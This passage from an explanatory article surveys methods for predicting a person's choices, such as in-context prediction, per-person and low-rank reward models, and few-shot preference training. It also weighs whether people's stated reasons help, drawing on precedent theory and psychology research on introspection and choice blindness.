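|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
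| London trips | 21.6% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

As the person's choices accumulated, in-context prediction fell further behind explicit updating on four of the seven datasets, by as much as 17 points. On the other three, it improved about as fast but started lower. It was never significantly better than explicit updating. A newer model, or the same one with reasoning turned on, might make better use of the choices in its prompt.

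The model's estimates were useful mainly at the beginning. On three datasets, a learner with no starting information needed only one real choice to match the accuracy of a learner that began with the estimates. Measured by log loss, the estimates were about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 other people. The plausible ranges Qwen3-32B gave for each trade-off were also far too narrow, and the researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before a learner could use them well.

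Longer histories don't necessarily help either. Even with hundreds of answers in the prompt, Peng and colleagues' digital twins were barely more accurate than the same model without personal data.

### A separate model for each person

Researchers can train a separate model on each person's history instead of putting that history in a prompt. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for taste in research ideas. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The team trained a separate reward model for each of the five judges, using that judge's ratings for 320 of the requests, and tested it on pairs of ideas from the other 80.

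If a reward model trained on someone else's ratings predicts a person as well as one trained on her own, the model has learned a taste that many people share. The table shows how well each reward model predicted the two human researchers.

| Whose ratings the reward model learned from | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
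| One of the three language models | 54.4–67.1% | 45.8–62.0% |

Training a reward model on a researcher's own ratings instead of her colleague's improved accuracy by only 1.9 points for one researcher and 5.3 points for the other. Random guessing would score 50%, so most of what the reward models had learned was taste the two researchers share. The language models' ratings were much less useful for predicting either researcher, though the comparison is not quite equivalent because the reward models trained on those ratings also received a literature review as input.

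Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model to write ideas for that judge. The two researchers compared these ideas with ones from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. One preferred the personalised ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. This is weak evidence, since 30 coin tosses produce 19 or more heads about one time in ten.

A written description of how a person decides can also replace a separate set of weights. In *Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model first searches for a formula that describes how a demographic group chooses. It then writes a description of how a particular member of the group decides, and revises that description in response to errors in predicting the person's choices. On real travel and vaccination data, this method beat the strongest alternative by at least 6.5% on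 F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The method also uses personal characteristics, so the result does not show how much the choices alone contributed.

### Learning from many people at once

Few people would rate 1,600 items to train an assistant. But a system can learn from many people, as with a population prior, and use a new person's few choices only to learn what is particular to her. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for "low-rank reward modeling", takes this approach.

 

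The method extends the logistic choice model. A flight has obvious features such as price and duration, but nobody can list all the features that make one piece of writing better than another. Bose and colleagues therefore learn the features from data:

P(person i prefers a to b) = σ(wᵢ · (R(a) − R(b)))

R(a) is a short list of scores for response a, each from a different *basis reward function*. These functions are the same for everyone. The person's weights wᵢ determine how much each score counts for her. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

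Suppose one function rewards detail and another rewards brevity. Response a scores 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, and response b scores 1 and 2. If someone weights detail at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2, response a has an advantage of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so she would prefer it with probability 0.80. With the weights reversed, the probability is 0.40. The functions the method learns in practice need not have such clear meanings.

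Training fits the basis functions and all the original users' weights together to make those users' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new person, the system keeps the basis functions fixed and fits only her weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a result that ten comparisons are enough for this step. Freedman's own version also allows negative weights, so it can represent a person who dislikes something that others value.

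Bose and colleagues compared the method with a single reward model for everyone. The table shows accuracy for people whose choices were not used to learn the basis functions.

| Data | New people | Comparisons from each | Single model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
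| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suit the method unusually well because each scores responses by a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the formula assumes. Real people's tastes may not have this form, and accuracy for them is much lower.

The Reddit figures come from a test in which each of the original annotators supplied 150 comparisons. With 100 from each, the single model scored 60.0% and LoRe 66.2%. The extra data cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4, mostly because the single model improved. Some of LoRe's lead at 100 comparisons may therefore have come from needing less data to learn the tastes people share.

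The PRISM result is the strongest for real people. Ten points is a large gain from about four comparisons, which can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of people. Two earlier personalisation methods did worse than the single model on the same newcomers, scoring 58.2% and 59.0%, so adding personal information can make predictions worse.

Another way to learn from many people is to train a language model in the skill of adapting to a new one. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, short for "few-shot preference optimization", repeat the following steps:

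1. Pick a user and put a few of her past comparisons in the prompt.
2. Add a new request with two responses that she has also compared, but leave out her answer.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that the response she preferred becomes more probable relative to the other one.

The model has to use the comparisons in the prompt, because the user keeps changing and memorising one person's taste would not work. Adapting the model to a new person then requires only a few of her choices in the prompt, with no further training. The procedure resembles Qiu and colleagues' training on right answers, because the target is always the user's actual preference.

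Singh and colleagues trained a model on more than a million comparisons that language models made in the role of invented users. The descriptions of these users often left a preference open, which made the choices almost random. The researchers had a model add details until the choices became consistent, which reduced the entropy of a choice from about 0.92 bits, close to a coin toss, to 0.19 bits. It may also have made the invented users more predictable than real people.

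In a test with 1,500 simulated users, an automated judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 82.6% of the time. When the original model was given the same kind of history in its prompt, without the training, the figure was 63.2%. Fifty real people then compared responses to 11 questions each and preferred the personalised response to the original model's 68% of the time.

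These percentages measure how often people like what the model writes, not how often it predicts their choices. The training may also have produced responses that almost everyone likes better. In the simulated test, IPO alone, the standard preference-training method that this version of FSPO builds on, reached 72.4%. The comparisons with real people did not include IPO alone, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from knowing the person and how much from better responses in general.

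## What could a stated reason add to a choice?

The methods described so far learn from choices alone, so they learn nothing from a choice that everyone would have made. In the worked example, a traveller took a flight that was both cheaper and faster than the alternative, and the predictor's probability for each kind of traveller stayed at 1/3. Suppose she adds the note "it was cheaper". She didn't mention that the flight was also faster, so the note is some evidence that price matters more to her.

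### The likelihood of a reason

A predictor can treat the note as it treats a choice, by estimating how probable the note would be for each kind of traveller. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) takes this approach with robots. It asks people to compare robot behaviours and to say which features matter, and it uses every answer as an observation about the person's weights. For a choice c from a set of options x, followed by a stated reason r, Bayes' rule becomes

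P(θ | c, r, x) ∝ P(θ) × P(c | x, θ) × P(r | c, x, θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the *likelihood of the reason*, the chance that a person with weights θ who had made this choice would give this reason for it. If that chance is the same for every θ, the reason adds no information about θ beyond what the choice provides.

Suppose travellers who care mainly about price would write "it was cheaper" 80% of the time, those who care mainly about duration 10%, and those who care about both equally 45%. If she writes this, the probabilities that she is each kind of traveller become 0.59, 0.07 and 0.33. The predicted chance that she will next choose a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Seeing her choose a cheap, slow flight once had the same effect.

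If people often wrote "it was cheaper" out of habit, the likelihoods would be closer together and the note would be much less useful. The table compares several cases, listing the likelihoods for travellers who care about price, about duration and about both, in that order.

| What she booked | Likelihoods of "it was cheaper" | Prediction without the note | Prediction with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
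| A flight both cheaper and faster | 0.8, 0.1, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| A flight both cheaper and faster | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one | 0.8, 0.1, 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| A cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one | 0.95, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The reliable note adds 21 points after the uninformative booking but only 8 after the informative one, because the informative booking already provides much of the same evidence. Even 8 points is probably too many. Price is the only advantage of a cheap, slow flight, so almost anyone who booked it would mention the price, including someone who prefers fast flights and booked it by mistake. In the last row, which accounts for this, the note adds less than 2 points.

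### What makes a reason useful

Reasons therefore help most when the choice is ambiguous. They also have to be accurate, and the predictor needs a rough estimate of how accurate they are. If it treats the unreliable note in the second row as reliable, it will predict 0.71 when the evidence supports only 0.55.

A reason must also be relevant to later choices. Suppose the traveller takes the expensive, fast flight, which on its own would lower the prediction to 0.29, and writes that she had a meeting at nine. If meetings are equally common among all three kinds of traveller, and anyone with a meeting would take the fast flight and say why, then the booking and the note together are equally probable for all three, and the prediction returns to 0.50. An accurate reason can thus cancel the evidence from a choice and stop the predictor from drawing a false conclusion.

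Repeated reasons also need care, because the repetition may add no evidence. If the traveller writes "it was cheaper" beside three bookings that were all cheaper and faster, a predictor that counts the notes as three separate observations gets 0.84. But if she wrote the second and third notes only out of habit, the right figure is still 0.71.

### Words and choices as one kind of evidence

The likelihoods in the table are invented. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to derive such numbers. It treats many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that she preferred it to stop.

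This approach needs two ingredients. One is the set of things the person could have done or said. The other is a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each of them into an outcome, because a sentence or the press of a button has no value by itself. The chance that a person with weights θ picks c is then

P(c | θ) = e^(β·U(ψ(c), θ)) / the sum of e^(β·U(ψ(c′), θ)) over every available option c′

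The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random. With two flights and β = 1, the formula is the logistic choice model.

The set of options matters because people interpret a statement partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have told it to, so the robot should infer that she wants it to go somewhere by a dry route.

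Jeon and colleagues discuss instructions, not explanations of past choices, but their method can also be applied to the traveller's note. Suppose she could write either "it was cheaper", which stands for taking a cheap, slow flight, or "it was faster", which stands for taking an expensive, fast one. At β = 1, the three kinds of traveller would write "it was cheaper" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the same probabilities with which they would choose the cheap, slow flight. If one note in ten is about something else, these become 0.81, 0.09 and 0.45, nearly the same as the likelihoods of the reliable note. Lowering β to 0.18 gives the likelihoods of the unreliable note.

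This derivation depends on guesses about what she might have written and what her words stand for. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified also applies to words, because speech is part of a person's behaviour. Inferring what she wants from what she says requires an assumption about how people talk, just as inferring it from her choices requires an assumption about how people choose.

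When people can give several kinds of evidence, the kind they choose is also informative. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected its movement, which suggests that stopping it was more appropriate. Similarly, a traveller who explains only one of her eight bookings may have done so because that booking was unusual for her. It would then be a mistake to apply her explanation to all her travel when predicting her choices.

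Putting words and choices in one formula also lets an assistant compare possible questions by expected information gain. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, asking for demonstrations of the desired behaviour first and comparisons later worked best. In the flight example, asking the traveller why she took the cheaper and faster flight has an expected gain of 0.26 bits, if the assistant considers only whether she mentions price. Asking her to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one has an expected gain of 0.35 bits. On these numbers, a well-designed comparison is better than asking for a reason, but people often give reasons without being asked.

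### Inferring preferences from messages

Lin and colleagues built a model along these lines for the messages in their flight-booking game. Since many of those messages both identify a flight and describe a preference, the model assumes that speakers have both purposes:

P(u | θ, x) = α × P_action(u | θ, x) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the message. P_action is the chance of the message if the speaker only wants the assistant to book the right flight now. Her preferences, θ, affect this chance only by determining which flight is best, and she picks words that distinguish that flight from the others. P_reward is the chance of the message if she only wants to describe her preferences, whatever flights are on offer. The researchers set α to 0.5, giving the two purposes equal weight.

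They collected 2,568 messages from 813 games and set aside 91 games for testing. After each message, the model updated its estimate of the speaker's eight weights. The score is how often that estimate picked the right flight in 1,000 new sets of three. For comparison, the table includes predictors that were given the exact values of some weights and no information about the rest.

| What the predictor used | Accuracy on new flights |
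|---|---|
| Only the flight that the message pointed to | 52.8% |
| Only the preferences that the message described | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of two of the eight weights | 51.5% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight weights | 60.2% |

Using both sources was 6.3 points better than using the flight alone. The advantage was generally largest after few messages, as the worked example suggests. Speakers tended to mention their strongest preferences, which are rarely clear from a single flight. In later rounds they often repeated them, while each new flight still provided evidence about all eight features.

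The model could not always distinguish messages that expressed a general preference from those that only identified a flight. Someone who writes "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may just be naming the airline to identify the flight. A predictor that chose correctly in every round between relying on the flight and relying on the description would have scored 62.9%.

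The 6.3-point gain is a flawed measure of how much reasons add. The speakers described the flight they wanted but did not select it, so the model had to infer their choice from each message, and it was right only 74% of the time. A real choice history has no such errors, so the choices-only baseline would probably have been stronger with one. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which the model had misidentified the flight, combining both sources beat using the descriptions alone by about 6 points after six messages, compared with about 2 when all rounds were included.

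The game also made it easier to learn from words. The researchers gave each speaker a list of preferences, so speakers did not have to work out what they wanted, and awarded points for good communication. They tested the model on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. The result shows that a model can learn from words when speakers know their preferences and try to convey them, but a real traveller may do neither.

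### Reasons as precedents

In these models, a reason affects later predictions by changing the estimated weights. Legal theorists have a way to apply reasons to new cases without numbers. Courts often explain their decisions, and later courts must work out what those decisions commit them to. Horty (2011) set out to describe the logic of this practice in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*. His account, which builds on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, is now known as the *reason model*.

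*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) presents the model in terms of *factors*, facts that favour one side or the other. A past case has a set of factors, an outcome, and the court's stated reason, which is one or more of the factors that favoured the outcome. By giving that reason, the court ranked it above all the opposing factors in the case. A later court may reach any decision whose ranking does not contradict the earlier ones.

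The rival *result model* does not use the court's reason. A later court must follow the earlier decision only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one, meaning it has every factor that favoured that side before and no opposing factor that the earlier case lacked.

If a traveller's past bookings serve as precedents, the two models can differ on what she should do next. Suppose she once booked a cheap flight that left at six in the morning and had a friend of hers on board, and she wrote "it was cheap" as her reason. Today she considers another cheap flight at six, without the friend. Under the result model, the old booking doesn't commit her to this one, because one of the factors in its favour is missing. Under the reason model, she has already ranked cheapness above an early start, so she should book again. If today's flight also had two stops, she could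 turn it down without contradicting herself, since she has never ranked cheapness above avoiding stops.

One objection to the reason model is that a later court may change an earlier court's reason. Mullins gives the example of a court that lets a passenger bring an assistance dog onto a plane despite a hygiene risk. The dog is on a leash, but the court's stated reason is only that it is an assistance animal. When a second passenger arrives with an assistance dog that is not on a leash, a later court could say that the first decision also depended on the leash. Britain's House of Lords once used this method to avoid an unwelcome rule about injuries caused by fellow employees. It confined earlier decisions to employees engaged in the same activity.

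Mullins proves that if courts can do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Each past reason can expand to include every favourable fact of its case, so the court's original words no longer constrain anyone. The traveller's note has the same weakness, because "it was cheap" might be short for "it was cheap and my friend was on it". A predictor that always reads her notes as narrowly as possible will gain nothing from them.

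Mullins defends the model by arguing that such reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling. It can't reverse the old outcome or rely on facts that the old case lacked, and related decisions can make a narrow reading harder to maintain. Later notes can help a predictor in the same way. If the traveller books another cheap flight at six, this time without a friend on board, and again writes "it was cheap", the friend probably mattered little the first time.

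Prices and durations raise a further difficulty because they come in degrees. If the traveller's note shows that a fare of $100 was low enough to outweigh an early start, it doesn't follow that $140 would be. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) reports that an earlier extension of the reason model to such facts also collapsed into the result model, and proposes a repair. Even so, a court has a duty to respect precedents, while a traveller may contradict her earlier ranking whenever she likes. The reason model can therefore describe what would be consistent for her, but not how likely she is to do it.

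### When different reasons matter on different days

A traveller who takes a fast flight on Monday and a cheap one on Friday may not be inconsistent, because different things may matter to her on the two days. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, develop a theory of such changes. Standard theories of rational choice treat a person's basic preferences as fixed. Dietrich and List let them depend on her *motivating reasons*, the considerations that affect her preferences at the time. If M is the set of these reasons, then

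she likes x at least as much as y exactly when {reasons in M true of x} ≥ {reasons in M true of y}

The symbol ≥ stands for a *weighing relation*, which compares combinations of reasons and stays the same when M changes. Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they meet two conditions:

- She is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both.
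- Her preference between two options does not change when she gains a new motivating reason that is true of neither.

For example, if she starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, that alone should not change her preference between two restaurants that serve no wine.

Suppose the traveller ranks flights that are both cheap and fast first, then those that are only fast, then those that are only cheap, then those that are neither. On work trips both price and speed motivate her, so she takes the fast flight over the cheap one. On holiday only price motivates her, so she takes the cheap one. If a predictor assumes fixed weights and has data on one booking of each kind, its best estimate will be that she cares about price and speed equally, and it will assign each flight a probability of 0.50 for her next trip. If her notes reveal which reasons motivated each booking, the predictor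 can learn the pattern, but it still needs information about what kind of trip comes next.

The theory also shows why a predictor should be careful about combining separate reasons into one ranking. Dietrich and List describe a buyer choosing among three cars: one fast and big, one fast and environmentally friendly, and one big and environmentally friendly. The buyer can rank speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed, and still rank the cars consistently in every motivational state. A predictor that learned the first two rankings and inferred that speed comes before environmental friendliness would be wrong. The ranking of reasons can't be circular in this way if there are also cars with just one of the three properties and a car with none, because the buyer must then rank all the cars in a single order when all three reasons are active.

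In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Schwarz questions whether the considerations in Dietrich and List's theory are what people ordinarily mean by reasons. If someone always takes coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one, the theory can explain her choices equally well by the taste or by the colour of the cup. Her choices alone cannot identify the real reason. An accurate stated reason could, but the theory does not explain how to find it.

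In Schwarz's other example, a person says she is carrying an umbrella because it is raining. She values staying dry, and the rain is a fact about the situation that makes the umbrella useful. People often cite such facts to explain their choices. A predictor would be wrong to add rain to the list of things she likes.

The traveller's note about her nine o'clock meeting is a reason of the same kind. It does not describe anything she likes about flights, and in the earlier calculation it only cancelled the evidence from her booking. But if the predictor also assumes she wants to arrive on time, the note suggests she will take fast flights on other mornings when she has a meeting. An assistant could use this to predict her next booking only if it had access to her calendar as well as the list of flights.

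## Do people know why they choose as they do?

The calculations with the traveller's note involved guessing how likely each kind of traveller was to write "it was cheaper". That likelihood depends on whether people know why they chose as they did. If the traveller chose because of price and knows it, her note is good evidence about her next booking. If she is only making a sensible guess about her reasons, the note is more like the unreliable one, which barely changed the prediction. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about which is more common.

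### The case against self-knowledge

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic challenge to the idea that people know why they choose as they do. It collects experiments in which researchers changed something about a situation, measured the effect on people's behaviour, and then asked those people what had influenced them.

In one study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was best. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Knit or sheerness would have sounded like a better reason, but the pairs didn't differ in either. A predictor that used such a reason would infer a preference for a certain knit or sheerness, though the choice was no evidence of one.

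In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the related answer, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

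People also named causes that had no effect. The noise of a power saw outside the room during a film did not change the audience's ratings, but 55% of the audience said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own choices using general theories about what causes what. Someone who enjoyed a party and says "I liked the people" may simply be drawing on the common idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. If so, an outsider with the same theories should explain her behaviour just as well.

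The article reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Women read a woman's application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities, then estimated how each fact had affected each rating. Separate observers, who never saw the application, predicted the effects from short descriptions of the facts. The table shows correlations.

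| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that a superb academic record should count. The observers' predictions were also accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The same standard suits someone predicting a person's decisions, because a reason that anyone could have guessed from the options reveals little about that person.

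The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson concede. They mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A reason can also be true but incomplete. If the word pairs raised the share of Tide answers from 10% to 20%, about half of those who said Tide would have said it anyway, and their mothers' use of Tide may have been the real cause for them.

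Another problem with the job-application experiment is that each woman read only one version, so the researchers could compare only group averages, and each correlation is based on only five facts. They therefore could not tell whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her judgment. Critics later objected to some of the statistical tests as well, and a reanalysis of the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

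### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to examine individual reports. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

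Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The detection rate rises to at most 26% if we include participants who mentioned something suspicious afterwards. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they had as long as they liked to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

The participants explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped choices found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations must have been invented, such as one that cited dark hair when the participant had picked the blonde. Others fit the original choice instead of the swapped one. For example, one participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he or she had chosen her because she smiled.

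Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that follow-up interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to speak up. The effect also occurs with products people can taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed at least half. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, the finding holds after researchers allow for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

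Confidence and detail are poor signs that a stated reason is accurate. If an assistant recorded the wrong flight and asked a traveller why she chose it, she might well give a fluent explanation for a flight she hadn't chosen.

The experiments prove less about the reasons people give for choices they did make. A participant who is handed the wrong photograph and trusts the experimenter can describe what is attractive about the face in it. The researchers measured how similar the faces were, but two very different faces can be almost equally attractive, in which case a swap matters little to the person choosing. Johansson and colleagues themselves present the idea that people usually invent their reasons, even for choices they did make, as a radical reading of their results.

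### Which reports deserve trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to the sceptics with a theory of when people can report on their own thinking. In their account, a person can reliably report what she was paying attention to, because that information was in her short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something she wasn't paying attention to, she has to infer an answer. For example, few shoppers judging the quality of stockings would think about the position of each pair, so they would have to infer whether it affected their choice.

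For the same reason, people can report their thoughts more accurately by thinking aloud while they decide than by recalling them later, when their memories have faded. Answers to questions about a whole series of decisions ("How did you do these tasks?") are even less reliable, because people have to build a general answer from whichever episodes come to mind. Nisbett and Wilson also think that delay makes reports less accurate, and they expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. A note that the traveller writes while booking should therefore be more reliable than her answer to a questionnaire about last year's trips.

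The theory gives less support for trusting people's reports of their reasons than for trusting their other reports. Ericsson and Simon accept that for many activities, people may not have direct access to their motives, or any access at all. They also suggest a way to tell a memory from an inference. A problem-solver who only agrees that she used intermediate goals could be guessing. If she can name particular goals that fit the problem and the other evidence about how she solved it, she is more likely to be remembering them.

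Participants in choice blindness experiments can give specific reasons for a choice they didn't make by describing the photograph in front of them, so detail alone is weak evidence that a reason is real. Details are useful when something else can confirm them. If a traveler's calendar shows a meeting at nine, "I had a meeting at nine" is a better sign of a real reason than "the flight looked convenient."

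### Stated weights and fitted weights

A predictor usually needs to know how much a person cares about price, duration and other visible features, rather than whether she notices influences that researchers have hidden. *Policy capturing* measures this directly. Researchers ask someone to judge many cases, then find the *fitted weights*, which best reproduce her judgments in a weighted sum like the one for the value of a flight. She also states how heavily she relied on each feature, and the researchers compare the two sets of weights. If a stockbroker says that growth and earnings matter equally to him, but a step up in growth raises his ratings four times as much as a step up in earnings, his stated weights are wrong. Fitted weights can also be wrong when features vary together, as when all the cheap flights in a traveller's record left early.

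Early studies mostly used clinical psychologists, who diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, and stockbrokers, who assessed companies. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies also found some agreement, which was rare in the literature they had read. They attributed the agreement to training, since clinicians are formally taught which scores indicate which illness and could have recited those rules before seeing a patient. To test for self-knowledge, they suggested asking each stockbroker what weights his neighbour uses and checking whether that answer is as accurate as the one he gives about himself.

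A much larger modern study reached a more favourable conclusion about people's knowledge of their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. Nine attributes described each option, such as size and nearby traffic for homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

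The researchers also corrected what they considered a flaw in studies from the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In their own study, only 40% of participants did this. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute. If the fitted formula doesn't allow for a shortcut, a person who accurately reports using it will look mistaken.

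For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones. The table shows the average correlations and the share of participants who correctly identified their whole method of choosing. Random guessing would be correct 17% of the time.

| Choices | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, without people who used one attribute | Correct method |
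|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

People were thus good at describing what mattered to them, but less so at describing how they had combined those factors. Participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so their film choices had a consequence.

Morris and colleagues then ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each of several hundred observers saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to state that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers still did worse than the participants had, with an average correlation with the fitted weights that was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Observers who resembled the participant in traits such as age and background did no better than the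 others, which counts against the idea that participants had merely applied theories about people like themselves.

This is the best evidence that a person's stated reasons can contain information about her that someone else couldn't readily infer from her choices. Such reasons would help a predictor whether participants looked inward while choosing or had known for years that they wanted a big kitchen.

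But the observers were people, and a computer can estimate the weights from all 100 choices alone. Stated weights would help most when only a few choices are available, and market researchers have tried combining stated weights with choices in such cases. The study's attributes were also easy to report, because they were listed on the screen and were plausible reasons for choosing. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately under those conditions, though not more accurately than observers.

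Individuals' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers examined reliably identified the accurate people, including reasoning ability, experience with the type of choice and people's own sense of how well they knew themselves. An assistant will probably have to compare a particular traveller's notes with her later bookings to judge how far to trust the notes.

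A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports a far worse result for food. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that their choices implied was most important. A random pick would match 11% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the fitted weights, since 27 choices give a much rougher estimate of nine weights than 100 do.

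### Rankings are weaker than weights

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people's descriptions of their tastes also predicted their choices poorly. It tested a system called OPEN, built to learn which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4, then a leading model, listed ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN chose informative comparisons between features, and GPT-4 turned them into plain questions. After each answer, OPEN used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how much the user cared about each feature. In each version of the experiment, about 40 people answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*.

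Handa and colleagues also asked users to rank the ten features by importance. They turned each ranking into weights that fell steadily or steeply from the first feature to the last, and used these to predict the same 15 choices. The learned weights predicted the choices better, and they concluded that people's own rankings are a poor guide to their preferences.

Part of the difference comes from the format. A ranking does not show whether the first feature matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much, and the system's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its learned weights to a ranking. A ranking by importance can also leave out the direction of a preference. Someone who never reads celebrity news might rank it as very important to her decisions. Morris and colleagues asked for the size and direction of each weight, so the two results conflict less than they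 seem to. An assistant will learn more by asking the traveller how much she would pay to save an hour than by asking her to rank price, speed and comfort.

### Reasons in people's own words

In real notes about their choices, people rarely state how much weight they gave each reason. For *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) asked 86 people in Berlin to choose between two lotteries in each of 20 problems. One of the choices, picked at random, affected their pay. After every choice, the participants wrote how and why they had made it, typically in about 27 words.

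The researchers listed 47 possible reasons for choosing a lottery, such as preferring the one with the better worst outcome. They described each reason in words and wrote a formal rule for it that picked a lottery. They then used a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to identify which reasons appeared in each of the 1,720 explanations, and it usually found several. The lottery picked by most of the rules for those reasons matched the person's actual choice 95% of the time.

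That figure shows that the explanations fit the choices they accompany, but it can't show that the reasons caused those choices. Invented reasons would fit as well, just as the reasons people gave after the faces were swapped fitted the faces they were holding.

In the harder test, the researchers used 16 of each person's choices to predict the other four. They counted how often each reason appeared in the person's written explanations for the 16, then predicted the option those reasons favored overall, giving more weight to common reasons. For comparison, they made a second count from the choices alone, which included every reason whose rule would have picked the chosen lottery. The written explanations narrowed this list, since many rules can agree with a choice by coincidence.

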